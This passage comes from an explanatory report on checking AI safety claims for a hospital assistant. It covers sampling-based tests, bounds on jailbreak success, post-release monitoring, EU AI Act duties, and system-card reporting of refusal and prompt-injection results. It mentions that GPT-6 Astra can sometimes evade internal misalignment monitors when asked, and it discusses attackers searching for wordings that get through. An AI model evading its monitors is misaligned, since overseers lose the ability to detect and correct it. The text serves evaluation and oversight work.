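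The hospital can reduce testing by running a small test at each update in the conditions where results were closest to the tolerance, and repeating the full test if any of those results get worse. A small test can catch large problems, but passing it is weak evidence that there are none. Until the full test is done, the hospital can keep the old version, if its supplier allows that, or use a fallback. It should also ask for notice of changes to filters, since these can change refusal rates even when the model stays the same. Anthropic, for example, adjusted its safeguards for Fable 5.1 to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch.

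### Attackers

An average rate is no guarantee against an attacker, who can search for a wording that gets through and share it with thousands of other users.

The envelope gives some protection against an attacker who picks the worst approved condition, because the limit applies to each condition separately, but none against one who picks the worst wording within a condition. Nora is therefore honest to exclude deliberate attacks from the statement, but they can still happen.

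To make a claim about attackers, testers need to include the attack as a test condition, with a stated level of skill and effort. Suppose 40 skilled testers each spend 20 hours trying to get one forbidden answer, and all fail. The 95% upper bound on the share of similar testers who would succeed is about 7%. That bound doesn't apply to someone with 200 hours or a better method. Anthropic has stated that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and the strength of that statement also depends on how hard people looked.

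Domain certification is the only one of the three proposals with a bound that covers every possible prompt, and that bound applies to exact off-topic replies. Removing a dangerous tool still works under attack, because even someone who fully controls Nora cannot transfer money if Nora has no tool for it.

### Monitoring after release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) surveys the monitoring of AI systems after release for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. The center held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The report sorts monitoring into six kinds by what is tracked: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse,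 whether it complies with rules, and what large-scale effects it has.

It mainly finds that trusted methods are missing, and it does not recommend one. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." A written envelope partly addresses this by giving the operator a list of conditions to count and a rate to compare with. Even with an envelope, developers often won't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them, and privacy law or contracts may prevent the sharing of logs. Human reviewers also cannot keep up with a fast-growing service.

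Harmful requests are also rare in many products, which makes it hard to monitor how often the model fails on them. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 conversations, with one request each, contains about 10 harmful ones. A 1% tolerance requires 299 harmful requests with no failures, and finding that many would take about 299,000 conversations. Operators can use a classifier to pick out likely harmful requests for review, as long as they also review some random requests to estimate what the classifier misses.

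Automated monitors can cover more traffic. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools for signs of misalignment, which it says takes significant computing power. It also reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to. A lack of alerts is therefore weaker evidence of safe behavior when a model can control what its reasoning shows.

### What laws and system cards require or report

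Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, the accuracy users can expect, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Most of the hospital's statement would fit these headings, but the article does not require a failure rate for each condition or a confidence bound. The article would probably not apply to Nora, which answers questions about the hospital, but it would apply to a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first.

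The Act originally set this duty to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers will need to check which date is in force before making plans. Tuan and Sanyal report that Vietnam's AI law, in effect since March 2026, classifies AI in banking and insurance as high-risk and gives companies in those sectors until September 2027 to comply.

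Developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, already give separate results for some conditions. Anthropic's September 2026 card has separate sections for single harmful requests, harmless requests, longer conversations, malicious use of coding agents, and malicious use of agents that operate a computer. It reports resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) separately for coding, computer use and browser use. For each test, it also reports whether the model had Fable's safeguards or Mythos's.

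The system prompt is also a reported condition. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it uses on its website improved how Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 handled harmful requests, in single messages and in longer conversations. A company that uses Opus 5 through the API without those instructions should expect weaker results.

Language and length are less visible in the September card. Its headings for multilingual performance and long context are in the chapter on capabilities, and none of its headings on harmful requests mentions a language or a number of tokens. The introduction does warn that the quality of the model's output varies by language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more generally that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI expanded this warning six days after publication.

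A buyer in Delhi who wants to add tools to a Hindi product needs results for Hindi and tool use together. The most useful addition to a system card would be a table of the number of requests and failures in each condition. Buyers can use those counts to compute an upper bound on the failure rate and compare it with the rate they can tolerate.
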